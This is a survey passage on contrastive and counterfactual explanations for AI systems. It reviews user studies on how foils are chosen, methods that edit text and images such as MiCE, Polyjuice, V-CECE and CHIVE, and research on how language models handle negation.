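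The window scenario shows why hindsight can differ from prior expectation. In one version, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. Before anything happens, a reader may expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader can infer that she was hot too, or wanted to help Frank. The reader then naturally wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

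The result is less surprising than the figures suggest, because asking "what could have happened instead?" is almost asking for the foil. Answers to that question also correlate strongly with prior expectation (0.86), so the experiment can't cleanly separate the two. Participants chose from a prepared list, without the tone of voice or earlier conversation that would normally help them. These limitations don't affect the comparison with closeness. An alternative's similarity to the actual event only moderately predicted whether people thought the questioner meant it.

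Similarity did predict the noun ratings very well. The results probably differ because the two experiments gave people different ranges of alternatives. Many of the noun pairs were absurd, so a measure could do well by separating unrelated things, such as saxophones and bread bins. Besch and Gerstenberg offered three sensible alternatives in each vignette. Similarity may determine roughly what belongs in the contrast class, and expectation may determine which member someone has in mind. No experiment has yet tested both with the same material.

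Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the vignettes to four language models, all released in 2025 or earlier. They asked each model every question 50 times and allowed only a single letter in reply, with no room for reasoning. The table shows how often a model's most frequent foil matched the one that most people chose, and how much of the variation in its foil choices its own hindsight judgements accounted for:

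| | Matches, out of 15 vignettes | Variation accounted for by hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 3% |

Random choices would match about five times out of 15, so the two smaller models did little or no better than chance. The two larger ones often chose the same foil as people, but their answers about what could have happened instead predicted their choice of foil much less well. In a stricter analysis of individual choices, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's foils better than treating all the alternatives as equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. That is sensible advice for these four models, but it may be less necessary with newer ones.

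The results also count against using the nearest alternative by default. Suppose the forecast was for a mild, sunny day, but the day turned out hot and sunny, and the kiosk's owner asks what would have happened if it had not been hot. The owner probably has the forecast in mind, so the answer is that the kiosk would still have been busy. An explainer that looks for the nearest quiet day will instead describe a cold or cloudy day that the owner never considered. The experiment was about foils for people's actions, so this conclusion depends on people choosing alternatives to a condition in a similar way.

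### Contrasting a recommendation with a likely human choice

Explanation methods often take the foil from the model, for example by choosing the class closest to the one it predicted. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that this foil may not match what the user had in mind. They built a second model to predict the user's answer and used its prediction as the foil.

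Their task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, while the model of human choices, which the researchers had trained on earlier participants' answers, predicts resistance training. To find the reasons for preferring one to the other, a program computes

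$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

*g* scores how well an exercise *y* suits the person *x* in its intensity, benefits and setting. The weights *w*, learned from an expert's choices, show how much each score matters, and ∘ multiplies each score by its weight. Positive entries in Δ are reasons to prefer the recommendation, negative entries are reasons to prefer the foil, and zeros are omitted. GPT-4 turned the results into prose. Natalie's explanation is that pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including points on which the two exercises don't differ.

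The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Each person did five tasks alone, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The score on the last five, adjusted for the first five, measured what they had learned:

| Form of help | Correct on the final tasks | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
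| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |

Participants learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted with the answer they were predicted to give than from ordinary explanations, but the difference was less than half a question on a five-question test. The gap between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09), so the evidence that the right foil matters is weaker than the evidence that this design beats an ordinary explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise from their list met some of the person's needs and was worth considering. A random drug from a pharmacy would be a worse foil because it would be less likely to meet any of a patient's needs.

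Participants whose explanations used their own answer as the foil did not score significantly differently from those given predicted foils or ordinary explanations, even though a participant's own answer should be the ideal foil because nobody has to guess it. One possible reason is that participants who agreed with the AI had no contrasting answer and got an ordinary explanation instead. Everyone in this group also had to answer before getting any help, and the group reported feeling less competent and less free in their decisions than the group with predicted foils.

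Naming an alternative didn't improve decisions while the help was available. Participants were right 58% of the time with ordinary explanations, 56% with the predicted foil and 57% with their own answer as the foil, and these differences were not significant. It also didn't make people more sceptical of bad advice. The study's design partly explains these results. The simulated AI was deliberately wrong on some tasks, and the foil on those tasks was wrong too, so contrasting the two couldn't lead participants to the right answer.

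The contrasts with a predicted foil also helped some people more than others. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about openness to opposing views got 52% of the final tasks right, against 42% for those who scored low. The participants were all crowdworkers doing a single task, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards, so it isn't known whether the benefit lasts or extends to experts.

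### Naming a new value for a category or a number

This experiment named alternative outcomes, as did the user study of word-level contrasts covered under "Why a model chose one output rather than another". Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, named alternative conditions. They note that, according to one review, only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user testing. Their experiment used a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses three continuous features (units of alcohol drunk, body weight and time spent drinking) and two categorical ones (gender and whether the person's stomach is full or empty).

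The researchers divided 127 participants into three groups. Everyone first predicted the app's output in 40 cases and then saw the correct answer. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. All three groups then predicted the app's output in 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

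To write the counterfactuals, the researchers changed one feature at a time until the verdict changed. They moved weight in steps of 15 kg, drinking time in steps of 15 minutes and drinks one unit at a time. For gender and stomach they used the only other value. The results, with accuracy averaged over both sets of cases, were:

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
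|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but not than the causal group. The two explanations for John differ mainly in whether they name an alternative, since "because he drank 4 units" leaves the reader to work out how much he could have drunk. When the alternative was named, people gave about two more correct answers in 80, which could be chance. The effect on their opinions was clearer. The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but neither score differed significantly from the control group's, so the difference may only mean that the causal explanations disappointed people.

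Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation can increase trust without increasing understanding. They cite an earlier study of a simulated app for predicting blood sugar, in which users given contrastive rules reported understanding the system better but were no better at predicting what it would do. These users also tended to follow its advice when it was wrong.

The type of feature had a larger effect than the type of explanation. Participants were more accurate about gender and stomach fullness than about the continuous features (units, weight and drinking time). They also improved on gender and stomach fullness between the first 40 cases and the last 40, but not on the continuous features. This happened in all three groups, including the control group, so the explanations can't have caused it. Counterfactuals didn't help more with one type of feature than with the other.

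Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values matters more than whether a feature is categorical. In their materials, drinking time took 60 different values and weight took 36, while gender and stomach fullness took two each. A feature with two values has only one alternative, so the experiment can't show whether people learn as easily from a categorical feature with several values, such as blood type. The experiment also had no group that read a negated counterfactual, such as "had John not drunk 4 units", so it didn't test how much a named alternative improves on a negation.

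Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports this experiment and two more, which had 136 and 211 participants. Across the three, counterfactuals did slightly better than causal explanations, and people understood categorical features more readily than continuous ones. The thesis proposes a method that ensures that counterfactuals refer to categorical features. For instance, advice to move a credit score "from bad to good" may be easier to follow than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. But "good" covers a range of scores, and the model may not approve the loan at every score in that range. Replacing numbers with categories can therefore bring back some of the ambiguity of a negation, unless someone checks that every score in the named category gets the same decision.

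## Methods that generate alternatives for text and images

In a table, each feature has a set of possible values, so an explainer can find alternatives to "hot" among the other temperatures. Text and images have no such list. In a sentence, "hot" could be deleted or replaced with any other word or a longer phrase, and most of the results wouldn't make sense. Methods for text and images therefore have to generate a contrast class before searching it. Researchers first took alternatives from dictionaries of related concepts, language models trained to fill in blanks, and lists of edit types. Newer systems use a general-purpose language model to propose them.

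### Replacing a concept with a related one

Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, start from images whose contents someone has recorded as a set of concepts, such as {cat, sofa}. The concepts belong to a taxonomy, a hierarchy that places each concept under a broader one. In their example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. At the top is a universal concept that covers everything. An edit costs as much as the number of links on the shortest path between the old concept and the new one:

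| Edit | Path | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the cat with a dog | cat, mammal, dog | 2 |
| Delete the cat | cat, mammal, animal, universal concept | 3 |
| Replace the cat with an ant | cat, mammal, animal, insect, ant | 4 |

Deleting a concept counts as replacing it with the universal concept. "Had there been no cat" is therefore a larger edit than replacing the cat with a dog, but a smaller one than replacing it with an ant.

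The costs are the same in the weather example if we put hot, mild and cold under "temperature", sunny, cloudy and rainy under "sky", and both groups under "weather". Replacing "hot" with "mild" or "cold" costs 2, deleting it costs 3, and replacing it with "sunny" costs 4. Mild and cold tie because a taxonomy groups temperatures without ordering them. Breaking the tie requires giving the links different weights, which the method allows.

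The method doesn't alter the image. It looks for another image in the dataset that the classifier already puts in the target class, and it favours pairs where a small change in concepts comes with a large change in the classifier's output:

$$\sigma(a, b) = \frac{|F(x_a) - F(x_b)|}{D_T(C_a, C_b)}$$

Here *F* is the classifier's output for an image *x*, and *D*<sub>T</sub> is the minimum total weight of the edits that turn the concept set *C*<sub>a</sub> into *C*<sub>b</sub>. The program links every pair of images, gives each link a length of 1/σ, and finds the shortest path from the original image to any image in the target class. The explanation consists of the edits along that path.

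Filandrianos and colleagues also combine explanations for a group of images. For each concept, they subtract the number of times it is removed from the number of times it is added, then divide by the number of images. They tried the method on CLEVR-Hans3, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and on COCO, which contains everyday photographs. These preliminary experiments exposed a bias in a classifier's training data that the researchers hadn't known about.

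Every counterfactual here is an existing image, so it is a plausible input. But two photographs whose labels differ only in "cat" and "dog" will also differ in lighting, background and anything else the labels omit. Any of these differences could have changed the prediction.

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same research group, avoids this by editing the original picture. It takes the costs from WordNet, the electronic dictionary that Rodatz and colleagues used for negated words. The program finds the closest image in the target class and works out the insertions, deletions and substitutions with the lowest total cost that would give the original the same concepts. Giving an impossible edit an infinite cost rules it out. In one version, a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, selects the next edit. Other programs then outline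 the area to change, and a diffusion model (a type of image generator) repaints it. The process repeats until the classifier's prediction changes or no edits remain.

Even deleting an object from a picture requires a named alternative, because something has to fill the space. The researchers used the vision-language model to predict what was most likely behind the object. "Had there been no bus" might become a picture of an empty road or of a parked car, and a classifier could classify the two differently.

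On street scenes classified by whether a car must stop or can move, the edits changed the predictions of two conventional image classifiers in 84.8% to 88.9% of cases. Methods with access to a classifier's internals came close to 100%, though people may struggle to see why such subtle edits change the class. Spanos and colleagues conclude from the lower rate that these classifiers don't reason with human concepts. That may be right, but image quality also fell as the edits accumulated. They also warn that a generator may paint a blob that resembles a bus, in which case nobody can tell whether the classifier recognised a bus or reacted to the altered pixels.

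### Blanking out words and refilling them

Text rarely comes with concept labels, but a language model can suggest words that fit a gap. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) uses such suggestions to explain text classifiers. Its method, MiCE, is targeted, so it needs a foil, and the edit depends on which foil is chosen. In the paper's example, the question is "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" and the answer is "the drawer". The edit removes "not" if the foil is "on the bed", and changes "clean" to "dirty" if the foil is "in the laundry hamper".

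MiCE has two stages. The first trains an editor, a version of the language model T5, to fill in words blanked out of a text. The editor receives the remaining text and a label such as "negative". MiCE blanks out the words to which the classifier's score for that label is most sensitive, as measured by the score's gradient.

In the second stage, the program blanks out influential words in the text to be explained and gives the editor the foil as the label. A binary search tries different proportions of blanks, up to 55% of the text, with 15 refilled versions for each. The program keeps the three versions that the classifier finds most likely to belong to the foil, edits them again if necessary, and stops when one of them gets the desired prediction. In the experiments, the foil was always the classifier's second most probable label:

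| Task | Edits that reached the foil | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99% | 26% |
| Reading comprehension, multiple choice | 92% | 33% |

The edited texts were about as predictable as the originals under a separate language model, which suggests that they were fluent. The editor's special training mainly made the edits smaller. Without it, an editor still reached the foil for 99.5% of the film reviews but changed 36% of the words.

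In one review, changing the final score from 7/10 to 4/10 turned the prediction from positive to negative, although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews with very small edits. The editor removed scores such as 10/10 and 8/10 unusually often when the foil was "negative", and 4/10 when the foil was "positive". The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score, sometimes regardless of the rest of the review. Deleting the 7/10 might have shown that the score mattered, but replacing it with 4/10 also showed that a lower score pushes the prediction towards negative.

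A change to a sixth or a third of a text can easily alter several conditions at once. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to change the prediction, since MiCE doesn't check this. They compared its edits with human edits on 76 reviews and found that they were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. The human editors were trying to reverse the true meaning of the review, while MiCE is designed to reverse the classifier's prediction, so the difference isn't necessarily a fault. The search was slow for its time, at about 15 seconds per review.

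### Eight types of edit

MiCE lets the user choose the foil but not the kind of change. Polyjuice, from the same year, does the reverse. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained the language model GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences, each pair marked with one of eight codes for the type of difference. The user can specify a code, the place to edit, both or neither. These invented examples apply the codes to the sentence "It is a hot day and one kiosk is open":

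| Code | Type of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a negation | It is not a hot day and one kiosk is open. |
| Quantifier | Changes a quantity | It is a hot day and three kiosks are open. |
| Shuffle | Moves or swaps key phrases | It is an open day and one kiosk is hot. |
| Lexical | Changes one word or noun phrase | It is a cold day and one kiosk is open. |
| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase | It is a day of cool sunshine and one kiosk is open. |
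| Insert | Adds a short phrase | It is a hot, sunny day and one kiosk is open. |
| Delete | Removes a short phrase | It is a day and one kiosk is open. |
| Restructure | Changes the grammatical structure | One kiosk is open on this hot day. |

Negation is only one of the edits in this table. The lexical edit uses a contrary of "hot", the inserted phrase adds sunshine and keeps the heat, and the resemantic edit replaces the heat with cool sunshine. The last two correspond to different readings of "sunny rather than hot". Negation can also be worded in different ways, and the wording can affect a model's prediction. When Wu and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, replacing a word like "the" with "no" changed its "neutral" predictions to "contradiction" 93% of the time, while adding "not" did so about 43% of the time.

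Polyjuice's codes made some types of edit, such as negations and insertions, succeed up to 42% more often. Crowdworkers judged that 76% to 86% of the results, depending on the dataset, were likely written by a native speaker. But GPT-2 still chose the words, and *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (2024) reports that Polyjuice often introduced unrelated concepts, such as "Germany" or "dining room", and sometimes rewrote the sentence entirely. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the eight codes aren't exhaustive and that the training data make some changes more likely than others.

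Polyjuice generates sentences without using the classifier, which serves only as a filter afterwards (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). This has the added benefit of producing semifactuals, changed inputs that keep the same prediction, which a search for a different prediction would discard. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a classifier rated "It is great for kids" as positive and still did so when "kids" became "no one".

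Wu and colleagues proposed showing people the most surprising counterfactuals. They estimated each word's importance with SHAP, a standard method that hides words and measures the effect, and then looked for edits whose actual effect didn't match the estimate. For example, a model judged two questions about helping a friend with depression to be duplicates. The word "friend" had a low importance score, but changing it to "woman" in one question reversed the prediction. The score was based on hiding "friend", which doesn't show what happens when a particular word replaces it. Thirteen graduate students studied the scores, tried their own edits, and then predicted the model's response to new ones. The students were wrong on 45% of the surprising edits, barely better than guessing.

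Both systems needed a specially trained editor. *TIGTEC* (2023) notes that Polyjuice also depends on existing pairs of original and counterfactual texts, which many tasks lack. A general-purpose language model can now make all eight types of edit from a plain instruction, so newer systems do not need to train an editor.

### Asking a language model to explain its own prediction

The simplest way to use such a model is to have it write counterfactuals for its own predictions. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tests this approach. A model answers a question, revises the question so that its own answer would change to a specified one, and then answers the revised question. In one example, a model correctly solved a problem about a box that ends up weighing 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed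 the starting weight from two pounds to three. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

They tried seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. The last step took place either in a new conversation or in the same one, where the model could still see its earlier answer and the requested target. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models, with the simplest prompt:

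| Task | Target reached, new conversation | Target reached, same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no decisions about people, such as loans | 33–90% | 9–90% |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65–88% | 35–100% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 42–99% | 32–100% |
| School mathematics problems | 0–13% | 17–86% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 23–91% | 29–98% |

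The zeros for income come from a small model that hardly ever produced a usable revision. The mathematics results are harder to dismiss, because every model did much better when the target was visible. Testing in a new conversation is fairer, since a counterfactual explanation should describe what the model would predict from the changed input alone. But a mathematics problem requires an exact number, so some failures there are probably arithmetic mistakes.

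A counterfactual should reach the target without changing the input far more than necessary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured this excess change using descriptions of people and houses based on two to four features. Each dataset had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, few enough to get a model's prediction for every one and find the nearest counterfactual exactly.

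When simply asked for a counterfactual, models nearly always produced one that changed the prediction, but rarely the one closest to the original input. OpenAI's o3 changed the prediction every time. But when asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it returned the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This is a valid counterfactual, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know whether one more bedroom would be enough.

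When the seven models were asked for the smallest possible change, they had the opposite problem. Many of their edits on the income data were too small to cross the decision boundary, so their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found a nearest counterfactual 15% of the time, up from 3% without the instruction. Unstable predictions explain few of the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

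All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. One can check any model the same way, by submitting the proposed counterfactual in a new conversation and reading the model's answer.

### Masking parts of a prompt

These tests involve a definite answer, but people mostly use language models to produce free text. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ask which parts of a prompt give the output some property, such as toxicity. Provost was one of the two researchers who had earlier explained website classifiers by listing words to remove. Extending that idea to generated text raised four problems:

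- The output is a whole text, so a separate classifier reduces it to a score for the property of interest.
- The order and structure of a prompt matter, so the user decides whether to treat words, sentences or larger sections as its parts.
- A removed part may need a replacement. The researchers mostly used underscores, which indicate that something is missing.
- The same prompt can produce different outputs, so the program runs it several times and combines the scores, for example by averaging them.

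An explanation is a set of parts that moves the combined score across a chosen threshold when all of them are masked, but not when only some are. The program masks each part by itself, records the new score, and then tries combinations of the remaining parts. In the experiments, it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs of GPT-2, the average sentiment of the stories was negative. Without "horrible", the average was positive, although many individual stories were still negative. The explanation therefore holds only for the average. A user who wanted almost no negative stories would need a different explanation, if one exists.

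This is a negated counterfactual. Replacing "horrible" with "funny" would probably change the sentiment differently than replacing it with "sad". Goethals and colleagues note that the replacement should depend on the explanation's purpose, and they try paraphrases when considering how to act on a result.

They applied the method to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. Explanations averaged slightly more than one word for political leaning and toxicity, and just over two sentences for sentiment, where each part was a whole sentence.

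The political experiment used news headlines as prompts and counted how many of ten generated articles a classifier labelled right-leaning. A word qualified as an explanation if masking it brought the number below five. With only ten runs, the number can fall below five by chance. If 60% of the articles from a headline lean right and masking a word changes nothing, ten new runs will still give four or fewer about one time in six. For a headline with ten such words, at least one false explanation is more likely than not. The risk is below 1% per word when the true rate is 80%. More runs would reduce the risk, and the researchers used 100 for toxicity, which is much rarer.

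### An agent that proposes edits and tests them

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, let a language model name the alternatives and then measure their effects. Their system, CHIVE, came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme in August 2026. CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and investigates it in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
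2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers and writes a yes/no question that defines it.
3. **Investigate.** An agent, meaning a language model that can run experiments by itself, makes 10 to 15 different edits to the prompt. Each edited prompt gets 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the same yes/no question to all of them.
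4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code with a function that takes two numbers, called "max" and "min", and returns a random number. The result can be larger than "max". With 10 and 2 as inputs, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30.

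The agent also tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" still produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. As with "not hot", the result depends on the replacement. The semifactual with "upper" and "lower" is as informative as the edit that removed the error, because together they indicate that the model relied on names that suggest a range. If the agent had tried only "a" and "b", one might have blamed just the two original names.

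The agent's written explanations are often convincing, but the researchers don't treat them as ground truth because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn individual edits into claims, such as "renaming the inputs would change how often the error occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They discard the cases in between, which reduces the influence of chance.

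The claims then go through three more filters. One removes vague mechanisms. Another gives a new agent only a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and has it repeat the experiment, because such a description can be carried out in many ways. About 90% of the claims pass this filter. A third removes edits that changed several things at once, and again about 90% pass. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model.

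Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether one can predict the effect of an edit without running it. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. Giving it tools that translate the other model's internal activity into words or labelled features didn't improve its predictions. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive and checking them with experiments where possible.

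Training on CHIVE's results helped two Qwen models predict whether a given edit would change what they had done. Both improved substantially on new cases and came close to Opus 4.8, which only read the same conversations. This task is easier than the one Mayne and colleagues set, since the models judged an edit instead of inventing one. The training also gave no sign that a model had special knowledge of itself. In a separate test, two small models trained on the same data, and each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own.

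Other researchers have reused CHIVE. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) ran it on 4,000 prompts with a newer Qwen model. The training data included 1,753 edits that had changed a behaviour's rate either by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 10, so it contained semifactuals as well as counterfactuals.

### Choosing the alternative and controlling the edit

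The methods differ in who picks the alternative, in what else the edit changes, and in whether the result is something the model might really encounter:

| Method | Who or what picks the alternative | Unintended changes | Plausibility of the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual edits | The taxonomy and the available images | Anything the concept labels omit | High, because the image already exists |
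| V-CECE | The nearest image in the target class | Flaws in the repainted areas | Falls as edits accumulate |
| MiCE | The user picks the foil, the trained editor the words | Possible, as edits cover 17–33% of the words | Mostly fluent text |
| Polyjuice | The user can pick the edit type, GPT-2 the words | Sometimes unrelated concepts | 76–86% judged fluent |
| Self-generated counterfactuals | The model being explained | Often a much larger change than necessary | Often an extreme case |
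| Prompt-counterfactual explanations | Nobody, if a mask replaces the words | Few, but the mask itself may have an effect | Low, because prompts rarely contain such gaps |
| CHIVE | The investigating agent | A filter removes about 10% of claims for this | Usually an ordinary prompt |

An agent like CHIVE's is the most flexible of these methods for someone with a particular alternative in mind. If a language model predicts from a written forecast whether the kiosk will be busy, the owner can have the agent replace "hot and sunny" with "mild and sunny" or "cold and sunny" and compare the answers over many runs. If the owner doesn't specify alternatives, the agent will test those it rates as informative, which may not include the owner's.

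Whatever editor is used, changing only one thing can conflict with keeping the input plausible. Suppose the forecast reads "It will be hot, and families will be swimming until dusk". Changing only "hot" to "cold" leaves families oddly swimming for hours in the cold. If the editor also removes the swimmers, the text makes sense, but a different prediction could be due to either change. Replacing "hot" with "mild" causes less trouble because "mild" fits the rest of the sentence. For "cold", one can compare the predictions for four versions of the text, hot and cold, each with and without the swimmers, to see which change made the difference.

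## Negating, deleting or replacing a condition in the input

Suppose a language model reads "It is hot today" and estimates the chance that the beach kiosk will be busy. To find out whether the heat matters, someone could negate the condition, delete it or replace it with a named alternative:

| Edit | New sentence | What the new estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Negate | It is not hot today. | Which other temperatures are likely, and how the model handles "not" |
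| Delete | It is today. | What the model assumes when it has no information about the temperature |
| Replace | It is mild today. | How busy the kiosk is on mild days |

Even a model that handled all three sentences perfectly could give three different answers. Suppose 20% of days are hot, 50% are mild and 30% are cold, and the kiosk is busy on 90% of the hot days, 60% of the mild ones and 10% of the cold ones. The best estimates are then

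$$P(\text{busy} \mid \text{mild}) = 0.60$$

$$P(\text{busy} \mid \text{not hot}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1}{0.8} \approx 0.41$$

$$P(\text{busy} \mid \text{no information}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.51$$

If the model predicts "busy" whenever the chance is above 50%, only the negation changes its prediction. The best estimate after a negation averages over mild and cold days, much as "not moderate" averaged over the other doses in Hitchcock's drug trial. The best estimate after a deletion also includes hot days, because a day can be hot without anyone mentioning it, so it always lies between the estimates for "hot" and "not hot".

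Real models may not behave this way. Hardly anyone would write "It is today", so a model may react to the odd sentence rather than to the missing information. Switching off the column for "hot" in a table causes a similar problem, since it creates a day without a temperature. Deleting the whole sentence avoids the bad grammar, but people tend to mention extreme weather, so a forecast that omits the temperature suggests an ordinary day. "It is not hot today" is a normal sentence, but language models have often mishandled the word "not".

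### How people use "not cold"

Aina, Bernardi and Fernández (2018), in *A distributional study of negated adjectives and antonyms*, examined whether people use a negated adjective more like the adjective itself or more like its opposite. They took a collection of 2.7 billion words and treated each occurrence of a phrase like "not cold" as one word. They then computed word vectors and cosine similarities, as Kruszewski and colleagues did for nouns, and gave each negated adjective a score:

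$$\text{Shift} = \text{Sim}(\text{not cold}, \text{hot}) - \text{Sim}(\text{not cold}, \text{cold})$$

A positive score means that people use "not cold" more like "hot" than like "cold", and a negative score means the reverse. The average was −0.19 for 198 negated adjectives whose opposite is an unrelated word, as with hot and cold, and −0.04 for 185 whose opposite differs by a prefix, as with happy and unhappy. On average, then, people use a negated adjective more like the adjective itself than like its opposite. For example, the adjective nearest to "not small" was "small", followed by "smallish" and "normal-sized".

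These neighbours fit the mitigation hypothesis, on which negation weakens an adjective instead of reversing it, so that "not large" means roughly medium-sized. "Not hot" would then suggest a mild day, whereas the tendency to strengthen a negation into a contrary would make it suggest a cold one. The vectors can't show which reading is correct, because they measure how people use a phrase, not what it means. For example, "not dead" was also closer to "dead" than to "alive", although whatever is not dead is normally alive. Aina and colleagues suggest that negations appear in different contexts from opposites because people use negations for particular purposes, such as contradicting an expectation or being polite.

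If a model relies on such patterns of use, it may respond to "It is not hot today" much as it does to "It is hot today". Someone testing it by negation would then conclude that the heat made no difference. But word vectors from 2018 are far simpler than current language models, so current models would have to be tested to see whether this happens.

### Negation in current language models

Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reported in 2020 that the language models of the time failed to distinguish negated prompts from ordinary ones. They argued that training on large amounts of text didn't teach the models negation well enough. Those models are now outdated, but several tests from 2026 still find frequent errors.

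Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six small open-weight models unfinished sentences like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …". They checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct ending ("mammal") than to one that would be correct without the "not" ("frog"). Accuracy was 92–97% on sentences without a negation and 45–58% on the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%. Adding the "not" still made the correct ending more likely relative to the wrong one in at least 95% of cases, but often not by enough to make it the more likely of the two.

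The researchers traced many of the errors to the networks' later layers, where some components promote words associated with the negated one. Disabling the attention components there, which pass information between words, raised accuracy on negated sentences to 64–69%. In two models they studied in more detail, they found that earlier layers combine "not" with the next word into a representation of what remains. For "not gas", this representation promotes "solid" and "liquid". These models thus replace the negation with named alternatives internally, even when they answer incorrectly.

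Larger commercial models make related mistakes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any answer but Madrid, such as Paris, would be acceptable. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%. Six open-weight models ranged from 29% to 63%, and they were more likely to repeat the original answer when they were more confident in it. Few people ask such questions, so a model may sometimes have taken the "not" for a mistake, but this is unlikely to explain why about half the answers stayed the same.

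When a model did change its answer, the new answer was in the right category 87–98% of the time (for example, another city in place of Madrid). Models also tended to give certain answers within a category, and they were especially likely to fail when the question ruled out one of those answers. The researchers found components inside the networks that suppress the original answer and others that promote a favoured replacement, largely regardless of what the question excludes. If weather words work the same way, a model may treat "not hot" as one particular temperature, even though the input doesn't specify one.

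The wording of a negation can matter more than its meaning. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about simple inferences, for example whether someone who must be at a party is probably there. They negated the same questions in two ways, with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that …?") or with a separate word ("Is it not correct that …?"). The table shows how often four of the models were right:

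| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |

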